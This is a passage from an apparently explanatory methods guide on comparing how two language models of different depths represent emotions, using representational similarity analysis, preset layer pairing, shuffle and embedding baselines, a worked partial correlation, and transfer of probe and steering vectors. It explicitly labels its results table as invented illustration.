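Without Claude's vectors, Hollowell could compare the models only through published results such as the correlations with human ratings, which don't determine how similar the models' axes are. If Claude's valence axis has a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings and Gemma's has 0.72, the correlation between the two axes over the same 45 emotions could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.99. Publishing the table of distances between Claude's 171 emotions would allow an RSA without revealing the vectors or the number of layers.

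### A protocol for a 32-layer and a 42-layer model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) represent emotions similarly.

1. **Use the same texts.** Both models read the same stories about 171 emotions, written by a third model. The average over tokens starts at the same word in both. The 50th token won't do, because different tokenizers split the text differently.
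2. **Fix the pairing rule.** Before extracting any vectors, the researcher registers a depth of two-thirds, rounded to the nearest layer and counted from 0. This gives layer 21 of Apertus and layer 28 of Gemma.
3. **Compute the full grid.** RSA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other gives 32 × 42 = 1,344 correlations. The preset pair is the main result, and the rest are exploratory.
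4. **Add the baselines.** The researcher shuffles the emotion labels in one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, and records both the preset pair's correlation and the highest in the grid. Vectors built from each model's token embeddings show how much agreement comes from the words alone.
5. **Report the neighbours.** The nine pairs formed by layers 20 to 22 and layers 27 to 29 show whether the result depends on the exact layers.

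Here is a set of invented results:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Preset pair, layers 21 and 28 | 0.66 |
| The nine pairs around it | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Best pair in the grid, layers 24 and 15 | 0.82 |
| Token embeddings of the two models | 0.60 |
| Shuffled labels, preset pair (95th percentile) | 0.06 |
| Shuffled labels, best pair (95th percentile) | 0.10 |

The preset pair is far above the shuffles, so the two arrangements are related. But it is only 0.06 above the embeddings, and much of the agreement could come from the words in the stories. A partial correlation can estimate what is left. If the tables at layers 21 and 28 each have a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the two embedding tables, the partial correlation is

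$$\frac{0.66 - 0.70 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} = 0.33$$

The models would then share some structure beyond the words, but much less than 0.66 suggests.

The best pair matches a late layer of Apertus with an early layer of Gemma. This would fit the depths at which valence is clearest in each model, but it goes against the usual finding that early layers match early layers. The researcher should test the pair on new stories before drawing conclusions from it.

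To compare the "afraid" direction alone, the researcher needs a map between the two models' activations. The researcher fits maps both ways between layers 21 and 28 on several thousand ordinary texts, then uses one to carry Apertus's "afraid" direction into Gemma. As within one model, the researcher has to judge the carried direction's cosine with Gemma's own "afraid" vector against its cosines with the vectors for the other 170 emotions. The researcher can then use the carried probe to classify held-out stories, and steer Gemma with the carried steering vector to see whether its output changes.

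*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has good controls for the steering test. It compares each carried vector with the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector carried by a rotation fitted to shuffled concept pairs. It fits the real rotation on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stem with them, so a rotation fitted on "fear" is not tested on "fearful".

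If the transfer fails, either the models represent fear differently or the map doesn't work for emotional text. The researcher can test the map by measuring how well it predicts Gemma's activations on the stories. If it predicts them badly, adding stories about unrelated emotions to the fitting texts may help, as long as none of them involve fear.
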